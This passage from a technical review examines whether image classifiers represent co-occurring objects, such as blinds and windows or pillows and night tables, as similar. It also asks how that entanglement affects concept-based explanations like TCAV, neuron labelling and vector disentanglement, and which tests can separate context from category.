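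The statistics are also fragile. The researchers excluded ratios more than three standard deviations from the mean. Judging by the degrees of freedom, this left 42 of the 50 contexts for the first set of objects and 39 for the second. Several of the effects they describe as significant have p-values slightly above 0.05. The ResNet-50 result is the most reliable, with p < 0.001 in both sets.

### Polar bears and ice

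Ohlan and colleagues conclude that ImageNet training does not teach a network which scene an object belongs to. Bracci, Mraz and colleagues had reached the opposite result with animals in *The representational hierarchy in human and artificial visual systems* (2023). They paired six animals with their usual surroundings, including polar bears with ice, gorillas with jungle and clownfish with anemones, but showed the animals on neutral backgrounds. They also matched the animals in twos by body shape, so that a polar bear and a gorilla have similar outlines but belong to different scenes.

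The study used representational similarity analysis, which starts from a table of how much the classifier's activations differ between each pair of picture types. The researcher then measures how well that table correlates with other tables, each representing a hypothesis. One table groups animals with animals and scenes with scenes, while another pairs each animal with its associated scene. A third is based on GIST, a summary of how edges and textures are laid out across a picture.

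AlexNet, VGG16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet, showed the same sequence. GIST fitted the early layers best, the division between animals and scenes fitted the middle layers best, and the pairing of each animal with its scene fitted the final layers best. The final layers also agreed fairly well with people's judgements of which pictures belong together, with correlations from 0.46 for AlexNet to 0.65 for GoogLeNet.

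The choice of scenes may explain the disagreement with Ohlan and colleagues. They note that ImageNet photographs show an object's immediate surroundings but seldom a whole room or street. Ice or an anemone fills the background of an animal photograph, so an ImageNet network is trained on many examples of it, while a photograph labelled with a household object may show only a tabletop.

Colour may be a weakness of the animal pictures, because polar bears and ice are both white, gorillas and jungles are both dark, and a measure of layout such as GIST may not register this. The effect appears late, which counts against simple colour matching, but a second experiment is more convincing. Bracci and colleagues retrained AlexNet on sets of images that differed in how reliably each category of object appeared on its own type of background. They trained five networks at each level of reliability and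 applied the same analysis to a late layer.

| Co-occurrence of object and background in training | Correlation with the co-occurrence table |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 |
| 58% | 0.20 |
| 83% | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0.32 |

At 0%, an object's category gave no information about its background, and the effect vanished. The effect appeared when the training images contained the association, even if objects and backgrounds were paired arbitrarily and did not need to share a colour or any other feature. Of the experiments with isolated objects, this one gives the clearest evidence that co-occurrence in training causes a link.

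However, this is evidence about the link between a labelled object and its background. The object's category was the label, so at 100% the background alone was enough to identify it, and accuracy was 85%, compared with below 72% at the other levels. Such training encourages a network to treat the object and the background alike. A blind and a window in a bedroom are a different case because neither is the label. Testing the link between them would require varying how often two unlabelled objects appear together and then showing each one alone.

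Bracci and colleagues also scanned the brains of 19 people as they viewed the same animals and scenes. Visual cortex represented animals and scenes separately, and the researchers found no sign there that associated pairs, such as a polar bear and ice, produced similar patterns. They found a small effect only in frontal and parietal areas, with correlations of 0.16 and 0.18. This effect may have reflected the task, because participants had to judge how likely each picture was to occur with the previous one. The networks' final layers, unlike visual cortex, link an object with its surroundings, even though the networks were not given that task.

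### object2vec as a yardstick

Judging whether a network's similarities follow context requires a measure of context that does not depend on appearance. Bonner and Epstein (2021) built one, called object2vec, in *Object representations in the human brain reflect the co-occurrence statistics*. They took the lists of objects that annotators had labelled in 22,210 ADE20K photographs and applied the word2vec method, treating each list as a passage of text. The method learns a vector of eight numbers for each object, and objects from similar scenes get similar vectors. It never uses the pixels, so two objects cannot get similar vectors merely because they look alike.

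The object2vec vectors group objects by setting, such as kitchens, offices and streets. Bonner and Epstein also used ordinary word2vec vectors from a model trained on about 100 billion words. Those vectors also group objects by kind, such as aeroplanes with cars and bicycles. A researcher could calculate the cosines between objects in a classifier, in object2vec and in word2vec, and test whether object2vec explains anything about the classifier's cosines that word2vec does not.

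Object2vec compares objects by what they appear alongside, so it measures shared context as well as direct co-occurrence. It can supplement the pairwise counts and the WordNet baseline described earlier, but it can't replace either.

Bonner and Epstein used the vectors to predict brain responses to isolated objects, and the predictions worked best in a part of the visual system that responds strongly to scenes. This need not contradict Bracci and colleagues' findings, because responses to a kettle and a mug can both reflect the objects' link to kitchens without resembling the response to a picture of a kitchen.

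### Pizza and refrigerator in first-person video

Two studies from 2026 examined self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, instead of classifiers. *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning* used about 3,600 hours of head-mounted camera video from Ego4D. The researchers cropped each frame around the point where the wearer was probably looking, then trained networks to give similar outputs for crops from moments close together in time. A person's gaze may move from a cup to a kettle within a second or two, so this training can link objects that never appear in the same crop.

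The researchers tested whether a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and combines information across all of them, links objects that appear together. They compared the model's cosine similarities for pairs of objects with how often those pairs came up together in written descriptions of short clips. The model reproduced some of the associations, such as pizza with refrigerator and truck with motorcycle, but missed others that the researchers consider important, those among cup, fork and banana.

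This part of the study compares two grids by eye, without a correlation or a test against chance. Truck and motorcycle are both vehicles, so only the pair of pizza and refrigerator clearly suggests context. The misses are also ambiguous, because the descriptions record what people did, so a fork that was visible but not mentioned would not count, and because the cosines came from only 10 test photographs per object. Those photographs, from a collection called THINGS, each show one clear object in a natural setting. A pizza may be on a kitchen table, for example, which brings back some of the problem that isolated objects are meant to avoid.

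Firmer evidence comes from another analysis in the study, which compared the networks with vectors learned from co-occurrence counts in COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. It used centred kernel alignment, which is 1 when two sets of representations arrange the same objects in the same way. For the vision transformer, alignment was 0.41 when the paired crops came from a single moment and about 0.48 when they could be up to a second apart. For a ResNet-50, it rose only from 0.320 to about 0.325. Training on pairs of crops from slightly different moments can therefore strengthen contextual similarity, at least in the vision transformer.

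The differences between scores are more informative than the absolute scores. HMAX, an older vision model that does not learn from images, scored only 0.08 below the trained ResNet-50. Most of ResNet-50's alignment with co-occurrence may therefore come from how the test photographs look.

### Objects cut out of their photographs

Aubret, Triesch and Teulière (2026), in *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics*, used a segmentation model to remove the backgrounds from the THINGS photographs. They were interested in a common form of self-supervised training that pulls together the representations of two random crops of one photograph. They estimate that the two crops show different things about 15% of the time, such as a chair in one and a glass in the other. In those cases, the training directly rewards the model for linking objects that appear together.

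For each model, they averaged the activations for each object category, calculated the cosine between each pair of averages, and compared the cosines with counts of images containing both objects. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the chance that the cosines and the counts rank two randomly chosen pairs of objects in the same order, minus the chance that they rank them in opposite orders.

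| Model | COCO | ADE20K | LVIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| DINO, main network | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| DINO, projection head | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| DINOv2, main network | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| CLIP, main network | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.44 |

DINO is the predecessor of DINOv2, and CLIP learned to match images with captions. The projection head is a set of extra layers used during self-supervised training and normally discarded afterwards. Aubret and colleagues found that similarities in the projection head usually follow co-occurrence more closely than those in the main network. In DINO, the difference is large for COCO and small for the other two collections. An ordinary classifier has no projection head, and on COCO its similarities only weakly follow co-occurrence counts.

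In a further analysis of networks they had trained themselves, Aubret and colleagues compared individual pictures instead of category averages. For the main networks on LVIS, a collection with about a thousand object categories, tau was between 0.24 and 0.41 with category averages but between −0.01 and 0.05 with individual pictures. They attribute the lower scores to features that vary among pictures of the same category.

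The number of pictures per category could also be responsible. Suppose two categories have a true cosine of 0.5 and the variation within each is four times as strong as the category's own signal. The expected cosine is about 0.10 with one picture of each and about 0.48 with 100 of each, because averaging removes most of the variation. Common objects have more pictures in LVIS and higher raw co-occurrence counts, so cosines and counts would rise together even if every pair had the same true similarity. The COCO test, with about 14 pictures per category, should be much less prone to this. In that test, one network's best projection-head score fell only from 0.23 to 0.20 when the researchers switched to individual pictures.

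Aubret and colleagues also manipulated co-occurrence during training. They assigned ImageNet classes to random groups and sometimes paired a picture with one from another class in its group. In the best case, this improved recognition accuracy by 5.5 percentage points. The experiment shows that co-occurrence can affect what a model learns, but it didn't measure whether the grouped classes became more similar.

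### Separating context from category

Context and category are hard to separate in most of these tests. The first-person video study sorted COCO objects into ten contexts, and Aubret and colleagues used the same ten for one of their measures. In the video study's version, "savanna" contains elephants, zebras and giraffes, and "countryside" contains horses, sheep and cows. A network that had learned only about kinds of animal would still do well on such groups. Aubret and colleagues found that projection heads are worse than the main networks at recognising individual categories, so the heads' closer match with co-occurrence does not come from better recognition. But a layer could lose the ability to tell a fork from a spoon and still group both as cutlery.

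A more informative test would choose isolated objects so that category and context vary separately:

| | Same context | Different context |
|---|---|---|
| Same category | car and bus | car and boat |
| Different category | car and traffic light | car and pillow |

If the network has learned which objects appear together as well as their categories, it should represent a car as more similar to a traffic light than to a pillow. Testing this would require many pairs of objects that appear together and many that don't, matched for material, colour and shape. An untrained network should show no such difference.

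Even this design could not separate direct co-occurrence from shared context, because cars and traffic lights appear both in the same photographs and in the same kinds of street. Separating the two requires pairs that share a setting but rarely appear in the same photograph, such as blinds and curtains, and no study here tested such pairs as a group. Bracci and colleagues come closest to identifying a cause because they controlled the training images, but they studied objects and backgrounds rather than pairs of objects. For two objects such as a bicycle and a helmet, the evidence suggests that they are still represented as similar when each is shown without its surroundings, but it does not establish how much of that similarity comes from the objects appearing together.

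## What the links do to explanations and predictions

Suppose a classifier labels a picture a bedroom, and this is explained by the blind in it. If the network represents blinds and windows similarly, the explanation could be wrong even though the measurement was careful, because the vector labelled "blind" partly measures windows. It takes different tests to find out whether the classifier itself makes mistakes when one of the two objects is missing.

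### Red in the explanation of "striped triangles"

TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, is a popular way to turn a concept vector into an explanation. For each image of a class, the researcher calculates how the class's score would change after a very small step along the vector:

sensitivity = (gradient of the class score at the image's activation) · (concept vector)

TCAV score = (images of the class with a sensitivity above 0) / (all images of the class)

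If the sensitivity to "blind" is positive for 80 of 100 bedroom pictures, the TCAV score is 0.80. The researcher then tests whether this score differs from the scores of vectors fitted to random images. Only the sign of each sensitivity counts, so a sensitivity of 0.001 affects the score as much as a sensitivity of 10, and a small change in the vector's direction can change the result for a whole class.

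*Explaining Explainability* calculated these scores for the class "striped triangles" in two of its Elements networks. Only stripes and triangles determine whether an image belongs to the class. In the network trained with all combinations equally likely, only those two concepts had high scores across several layers. In the network trained on images where only triangles could be red, "red" had high scores too.

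This result can occur even when the class score does not depend on red. In the imaginary network used earlier for the Elements datasets, one output was the share of red objects and another was the share of triangles. Subtracting averages in the second dataset gives a "red" vector of (0.89, 0.67), because every object in the "red" images is a triangle. If the class score depends on triangles and not on red, its gradient with respect to these two outputs is (0, 1). The sensitivity to "red" is then 0.67 for every image, so the TCAV score is 1. Even if red lowered the class score, with a gradient of (−0.5, 1), the sensitivity would still be 0.22, which is positive.

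The study argues that its trained network probably did not use red either. Of its 5,000 test images, 2,374 contained striped triangles, and the network misclassified none of them. This rules out a network that requires red, since it would miss blue and green striped triangles, but not one that uses red as extra evidence for a triangle. In the second dataset every red object is a triangle, so using red this way never causes a mistake on images that follow the rule. The count also leaves out the other 2,626 images, where false alarms could occur, but even a perfect result on those would not settle the question, because none contains a striped red square.

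A better test would be to recolour a red striped triangle blue and compare the class scores before and after. The network was trained on triangles of both colours, so both images would resemble its training data. Scores are more useful here than the predicted class, because a score can fall a long way before the prediction changes. Until someone runs such a test, it is plausible but unproven that the TCAV score for red is misleading.

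### Agreement between layers and with experts

TCAV scores can also differ between layers. In a ResNet-50, the vectors for "striped" classified more than 96% of test images correctly in every layer tested, but only a late layer suggested that stripes raise the scores for "tiger" and "leopard". To measure such disagreements, *Explaining Explainability* uses

consistency = |2 × (share of layers with a score above the random baseline) − 1|

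With four layers, the consistency score is 1 if all are on the same side of the baseline, 0.5 if three are, and 0 if they split evenly. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for 6 classes and 16 concepts in the ResNet-50, but 23% of the Elements values and 14% of the ResNet-50 values were 0.5 or lower. Low consistency is a good reason to distrust an explanation. High consistency doesn't rule out entanglement, because if the "red" vector contains some "triangle" in every layer, all the layers will give the same wrong result.

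Agreement with experts can mislead in the same way. The researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma, and the vectors for irregular and atypical features of a skin lesion had high TCAV scores for the malignant class, as a dermatologist would expect, but the researchers declined to interpret the scores. When they used images without vascular structures as negatives, the vector for "regular vascular structures" had a cosine of 0.11 with the one for "irregular vascular structures" and zero or negative cosines with all the others. The pattern disappeared with random negatives, so they suspect the two concepts' shared negative set caused it.

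There is a less worrying explanation for the similarity. The images for both concepts show vessels and the negative images don't, so both vectors should partly encode "visible vessels". Even then, a high TCAV score for "irregular" could reflect vessels of any kind. Using images of regular vessels as the negatives for "irregular" would remove the shared part. The study lists nine papers that could have benefited from checking for entanglement, several of them on medical images.

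### A neuron labelled both "night table" and "pillow"

Some explanations label single neurons instead of directions. In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023), Dalal, Sarker and colleagues labelled the 64 neurons of a late layer in a ResNet50V2 that they had fine-tuned to recognise ten kinds of scene, including bedrooms, kitchens and streets. For each neuron, they collected images that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum and images that activated it to at most 20%. They then used a method called concept induction, in which a program searched about two million Wikipedia categories for a label that fitted the objects in the first group of images but not those in the second. To check the label, they searched Google Images for it and counted how many of the pictures activated the neuron.

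The program's first choice for neuron 3 was "night table", and its second was "pillow":

| Label | Coverage | Pictures found with this label that activated the neuron | Pictures found with other labels that did |
|---|---|---|---|
| night table | 0.987 | 90.4% | 56.7% |
| pillow | 0.984 | 98.2% | 61.3% |

Coverage is the share of images in the two groups that the label sorts correctly. A difference of 0.003 in coverage decided whether the neuron was labeled "night table" or "pillow". Even high coverage is weak evidence for a label. The label "paper towels, jar" had a coverage of 0.999 for another neuron, yet none of the pictures found with those words activated it. Unequal group sizes could explain this. If 20 images activate a neuron strongly and 980 weakly, a label that fits none of them still has a coverage of 0.98.

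The percentages also need a correction. According to the paper, a picture counts as activating a neuron if it reaches 80% of the neuron's maximum, but the paper's own figures contradict this. For a neuron labelled "crosswalk", 80% of the maximum is 8.72, and 91% of the crosswalk pictures in the final test supposedly reached it, although their median activation was only 4.13. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, a follow-up by the same group, gives the same percentages for any activation above zero, which is probably what the first paper counted. It also gives the results for higher thresholds, and for neuron 3 combined with neuron 50, another neuron that responds to pillow pictures:

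| Activation, as a share of the maximum | Neuron 3, pictures from searches other than "night table" | Neuron 3, pictures from searches other than "pillow" | Neurons 3 and 50 together, searches other than "pillow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 56.7% | 61.3% | 46.5% |
| Above 20% | 27.7% | 28.2% | 9.6% |
| Above 40% | 7.7% | 7.2% | 1.0% |

A stricter threshold or a second neuron makes the label much more specific. But the follow-up gives the share of pillow pictures only for activations above zero, so it is unclear how many pillow pictures the stricter rules would miss.

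With the loosest rule, the label carries very little information. If 10% of photographs show a pillow, the probability of a pillow rises only to about 15% (0.098 out of 0.649) when neuron 3 is active. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because some of the other pictures, such as those found by searching for "footboard", probably also show pillows. The simplest explanation for the two labels is that the neuron responds to beds or bedrooms in general. "Bedroom" was one of the network's ten categories, and its training did not require it to distinguish a pillow from a night table. Pictures of stripped beds and of pillows on sofas would test this explanation.

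The choice of comparison pictures matters for other labels too. Pictures found by searching for "central reservation", "fire hydrant" and "road and car" also activated the crosswalk neuron, and Dalal and colleagues suggest that other features of roads were responsible. The neuron responded at more than 40% of the maximum to 1.5% of the Google pictures from other searches, but to 9.8% of ADE20K photographs without a crosswalk. This is probably because many of the Google pictures showed objects such as saucepans and wardrobes, while ADE20K contains many ordinary streets. A false-alarm rate for "crosswalk" is most useful when it is measured on pictures of streets without crosswalks.

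A repetition with different photographs and a different network produced the same kind of label. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, used an InceptionV3 trained on ten scene categories from the SUN2012 collection. They confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons, and 29 of those neurons were significantly more active on pictures found with their own label. One neuron, labelled "pillow, ceiling fan", responded to 88.8% of the pictures found with its label and 57.2% of the others. Another, labelled "bed, pillow", responded to 80.0% and 34.4%. Pillows and ceiling fans look nothing alike, so the most likely link between them is that both appear in bedrooms.

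The threshold looks wrong here as well. In the final test, 54% of the other pictures passed it for "pillow, ceiling fan", although their median activation was 0.21, compared with 3.03 for the neuron's own pictures. The repetition makes it more credible that concept induction finds related pictures, but it is no reason to treat the labels as names of single objects.

### How to test whether a classifier relies on the other object

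Concept vectors describe how one layer represents two objects, but the later layers determine how that representation affects the prediction. If the vectors for door and frame have a cosine of 0.97 but the gradient of the "bedroom" score is perpendicular to both, a small change along either vector leaves the score almost unchanged. Testing whether the classifier relies on an object requires changing the picture or the activation and measuring the effect on the output.

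For a window detector, the most direct test is to remove the window and keep the blind. The scores below are invented, and the detector reports a window whenever the score is above zero:

| | Window | No window |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| No blind | 2.6 | −2.0 |

Removing only the blind lowers the score by 0.4. But when the window has been removed, the blind raises the score by 3.5, enough for the detector to report a window that isn't there. A researcher who tests only the first edit could easily conclude that blinds hardly matter, so it is best to make all four versions of each picture: with both objects, with only the window, with only the blind, and with neither. The version with only the blind should show it on a plain wall. As before, editing a patch of bare wall shows how much the editing itself changes the score.

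In a second test, the researcher puts the object in an unusual scene, such as a bicycle in a kitchen. A drop in accuracy could come from the odd surroundings or from a poorly blended edit. To separate the two, the researcher can also paste the bicycle into another street, where the surroundings are normal but the edit is just as visible.

The researcher can add a multiple of one concept vector to the activation, instead of editing the picture, and see which outputs change. A TCAV score summarises the effect of adding a very small multiple. This test works only if the vector represents a single concept. In the earlier network that represented door and frame separately, the "door" vector fitted to ordinary photographs was d + 0.69 f, so adding it also added 0.69 of the frame vector. Large multiples can also produce activations that no real picture would.

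### What happened when researchers broke the association

In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher applied the first of these tests to a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts and then uses those predictions to choose a class. They trained the model to recognise attributes of birds, such as the colour, length and shape of the bill. After they erased the bill from a picture, the model still predicted the bill's attributes with high confidence, and it predicted two of them even with the whole head removed. This is one example, but it shows that accuracy on intact photographs doesn't establish which parts of a picture a model uses.

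In a network trained on German traffic signs, the digits 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.64. Removing the 1 barely changed either output, while removing the 2 changed both, which suggests that the network used the 2 to recognise the 1. But a comparison of accuracies suggested the reverse, because accuracy fell only for the 2 when just one of the digits was present. The researchers suggest that other correlated features may explain the conflict. Testing a single pair of objects may be too narrow for real photographs, because several other things can substitute for either object.

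Their computer-generated scenes give a clearer answer. Each image contained two to four shapes, chosen from six kinds, and the researchers controlled how often two kinds appeared together. They then tested the networks on images in which the shapes were uncorrelated. The table shows accuracies for three pairs that always appeared together in training:

| Pair in training | First shape | Second shape |
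|---|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| Torus and cube | 100.0% | 44.0% |
| Cube and sphere | 66.1% | 78.4% |

A torus is a ring, and an icosphere is a ball made of flat triangles. The network appears to have learned to detect the torus and to use it as the sign for both shapes, which would explain the accuracies near 44%. Suppose images with two, three and four different shapes are equally common. A network that predicts an icosphere whenever it detects a torus is right when both are present or both are absent. This happens in 7/15 of the images with two shapes, 2/5 of those with three and 7/15 of those with four, or 44.4% on average. For the cube and the sphere, the network seems to have learned a mixture that identifies neither reliably.

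With the full training set of 10,000 images, accuracy for the icosphere fell only when the correlation reached about 0.9, but weaker correlations were enough when there was less data. The drop did not appear on a test set with the same correlation as the training set. These networks had a label for each shape, but a scene classifier has none for door or frame, so the 0.9 threshold may not apply to it.

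*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari et al., 2025) found strong associations among the 40 labelled attributes of CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The attributes form two groups, one associated with women and one with men, and the concept vectors in a VGG16 network have a similar pattern. For example, the vectors for "beard" and "necktie" point in similar directions because beards and neckties are both common in pictures of men. Because the vectors came from the same unbalanced photographs, the similarity is better evidence of bias in the dataset than in the network.

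To test how a bias affects a network's predictions, the researchers trained a VGG16 to recognise blond hair after adding a timestamp to 40% of the pictures with blond hair and 0.5% of the others. The network did well on pictures without timestamps but poorly when every picture had one, so it had come to rely on the timestamp. VGG16's design is about a decade old, and the result cannot show how often newer models pick up such biases when researchers don't add them deliberately.

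### When using context is reasonable

Relying on context can help a classifier, since slats can reveal a window hidden by glare. Whether it is a fault depends on how often the association fails where the classifier will be used, and on how serious a mistake would be there.

Suppose one detector uses context and is right on 96% of ordinary pictures but 60% of unusual ones, while another ignores context and is right on 93% of both. The first is more accurate overall when fewer than one picture in twelve (3/36) is unusual. Since most test sets resemble the training set, the first detector will usually score higher on them, even if it will later be used in buildings where blinds hang in front of solid panels.

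Average accuracy can also hide poor results on the cases that matter. If the unusual pictures are those where a car has to stop, 60% accuracy on them would be unacceptable even if they were very rare. Researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for pictures with both objects, only one, and neither. The timestamp is a simpler case because it has no connection with hair colour, so predictions that rely on it will fail as soon as someone changes the camera settings.

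### Separating the vectors after training

Erogullari and colleagues propose a way to pull linked concept vectors apart while leaving the network unchanged. They fit all the vectors together by minimising

loss = L_CAV + α ‖C Cᵀ − I‖²

L_CAV is the usual loss for fitting the vectors one at a time, and here its solution points along the difference of means. C has one concept vector per row. If the vectors have length 1, C Cᵀ is the table of their cosines. Subtracting the identity matrix I removes the ones on the diagonal, leaving only the cosines between different concepts. The penalty sums the squares of these cosines, so a pair with a cosine of 0.6 adds 0.72 to the sum (0.36 twice, because the table lists each pair twice). The number α sets the strength of the penalty, and an optional weight β can make it stronger for chosen pairs.

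They measure how separate a concept is from the others with

orthogonality = 1 − (average absolute cosine with the other concepts)

In the invented matrix of doors, frames, walls and cars, the cosines for "door" are 0.60, 0.35 and −0.05, so its orthogonality is 0.67. The average can hide a single strong link. With 40 concepts, a vector that has a cosine of 0.9 with one other concept and 0 with the rest still has an orthogonality of 0.98.

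The method made the vectors almost or completely perpendicular within 300 rounds of fitting, in both VGG16 and ResNet18. The researchers tested it on CelebA and on generated pictures of birds in which each type of beak had a 70% chance of appearing with a particular tail. To check that the vectors still detected their concepts, they used the AUROC, the chance that a picture with the concept scores higher than one without it. The average AUROC usually rose at first, then settled slightly below its starting value. "Pale skin" gained the most and "young" lost the most. In a separate test with VGG16, values of α between 0.0001 and 1 gave nearly perpendicular vectors and a good AUROC, but much larger values made it drop sharply.

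Separated vectors can make edits more precise. The researchers added neckties to portraits using a diffusion autoencoder, a model that can turn a changed activation back into a picture. The original vector sometimes also added a moustache or glasses, while the separated one added the necktie with much less change to the rest of the face. The researchers showed selected examples and gave no count of how often each vector succeeded.

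In the timestamp experiment, researchers tried to correct the network by removing the part of each activation that lay along the timestamp vector. With the original vector, accuracy improved slightly on pictures with timestamps but dropped significantly on pictures without them. With the separated vector, the network did well on both.

Co-occurrence can explain the lower accuracy on clean pictures. If 15% of the people had blond hair, 93% of the pictures with a timestamp would show it (0.060 out of 0.064). The original timestamp vector would then contain a good deal of "blond hair", and removing the vector would also remove the feature the network needs. The researchers had also added a white box to half of the pictures with a timestamp and a tenth of the others, but the box cannot explain the drop because the clean pictures had no boxes.

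### Giving more weight to images with only one object

Separating the vectors doesn't change what the network has learned. If the network itself confuses two concepts, training has to change. Heidemann and colleagues multiplied the loss for images that contained only one of the two correlated shapes, so that mistakes on those images had a larger effect. They trained a separate network for each shape and tested it on uncorrelated images:

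| Shape | Correlated with | Correlation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icosphere | Torus | 0.88 | 93.4% | 97.0% | 12 |
| Cube | Cone | 0.89 | 91.9% | 95.2% | 12 |
| Icosphere | Torus | 0.94 | 71.9% | 80.6% | 14 |
| Cube | Cone | 0.94 | 75.6% | 83.2% | 18 |

The improvement was considerable, but the networks remained less accurate than those trained on uncorrelated images. Weighting can't create new images of one shape without the other, and the training set has few of these at a correlation of 0.94 and none at 1.

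The weight that exactly cancels an association follows from the four counts:

weight = √((both × neither) / (only the first × only the second))

For the invented photographs of windows and blinds, this weight is √((90 × 693)/(210 × 7)), or about 6.5. A larger weight would reverse the association. At a weight of 12, the weighted share of pictures with a window would be 52% when there is a blind and 78% when there isn't, so training would push the network to treat a blind as evidence against a window. The 7 pictures of a blind without a window would also count as 84, and the network might memorise them.

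Using a separate network for each concept can also improve recognition of concepts outside the linked pair. When torus and cube always appeared together, a shared network recognised cylinders only 77.2% of the time, although cylinders were not part of the pair. Separate networks raised this by 21.1 percentage points. The researchers think that a shared network normally uses some of the same features for cubes and cylinders, but that this one never learned them properly because it could predict the cube from the torus. However, running a full network for every concept would be slow for a system that has to respond in real time.

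### When separation removes a real link

Separating the vectors is useful to a researcher who wants to add a necktie to a portrait. Separating them before measuring similarity is a mistake, because the method makes the vectors perpendicular whether or not the network links the objects.

The two imaginary networks from the discussion of probe images show the problem. On ordinary photographs, the difference of means gave them cosines of 0.97 and 0.99, although only the second linked door and frame. Now suppose that we rotate the two vectors away from each other by equal amounts until they are perpendicular:

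| | No link | Link |
|---|---|---|
| True cosine | 0 | 0.50 |
| Cosine after separation | 0 | 0 |
| Error in the door direction | 3° | 17° |
| Error in the frame direction | 3° | 13° |

Separation recovers almost exactly the right directions for the first network but erases a real link in the second. A good AUROC would not rule out this mistake, because a vector 17 degrees from the true direction still has a cosine of 0.96 with it and would usually detect the object nearly as well.

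Some concepts are related by definition. CelebA has labels for both "no beard" and "goatee", and a network that represents them in opposite directions has learned a correct relation. The penalty treats a cosine of −0.9 the same as 0.9, so it would remove this relation too. It would also remove the relation between "door" and "door frame", which is correct if the annotators used "door" for the whole doorway.

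A network may have a single direction for two concepts that always appear in the same objects, such as red and triangle in the third Elements dataset. The penalty would still produce two perpendicular vectors, but the difference between them would come from noise or from the penalty itself. Before separating a pair of vectors, a researcher should measure the cosine between them on balanced images. If it stays high, the original vectors describe the network better, and the separated ones are best used only for editing.
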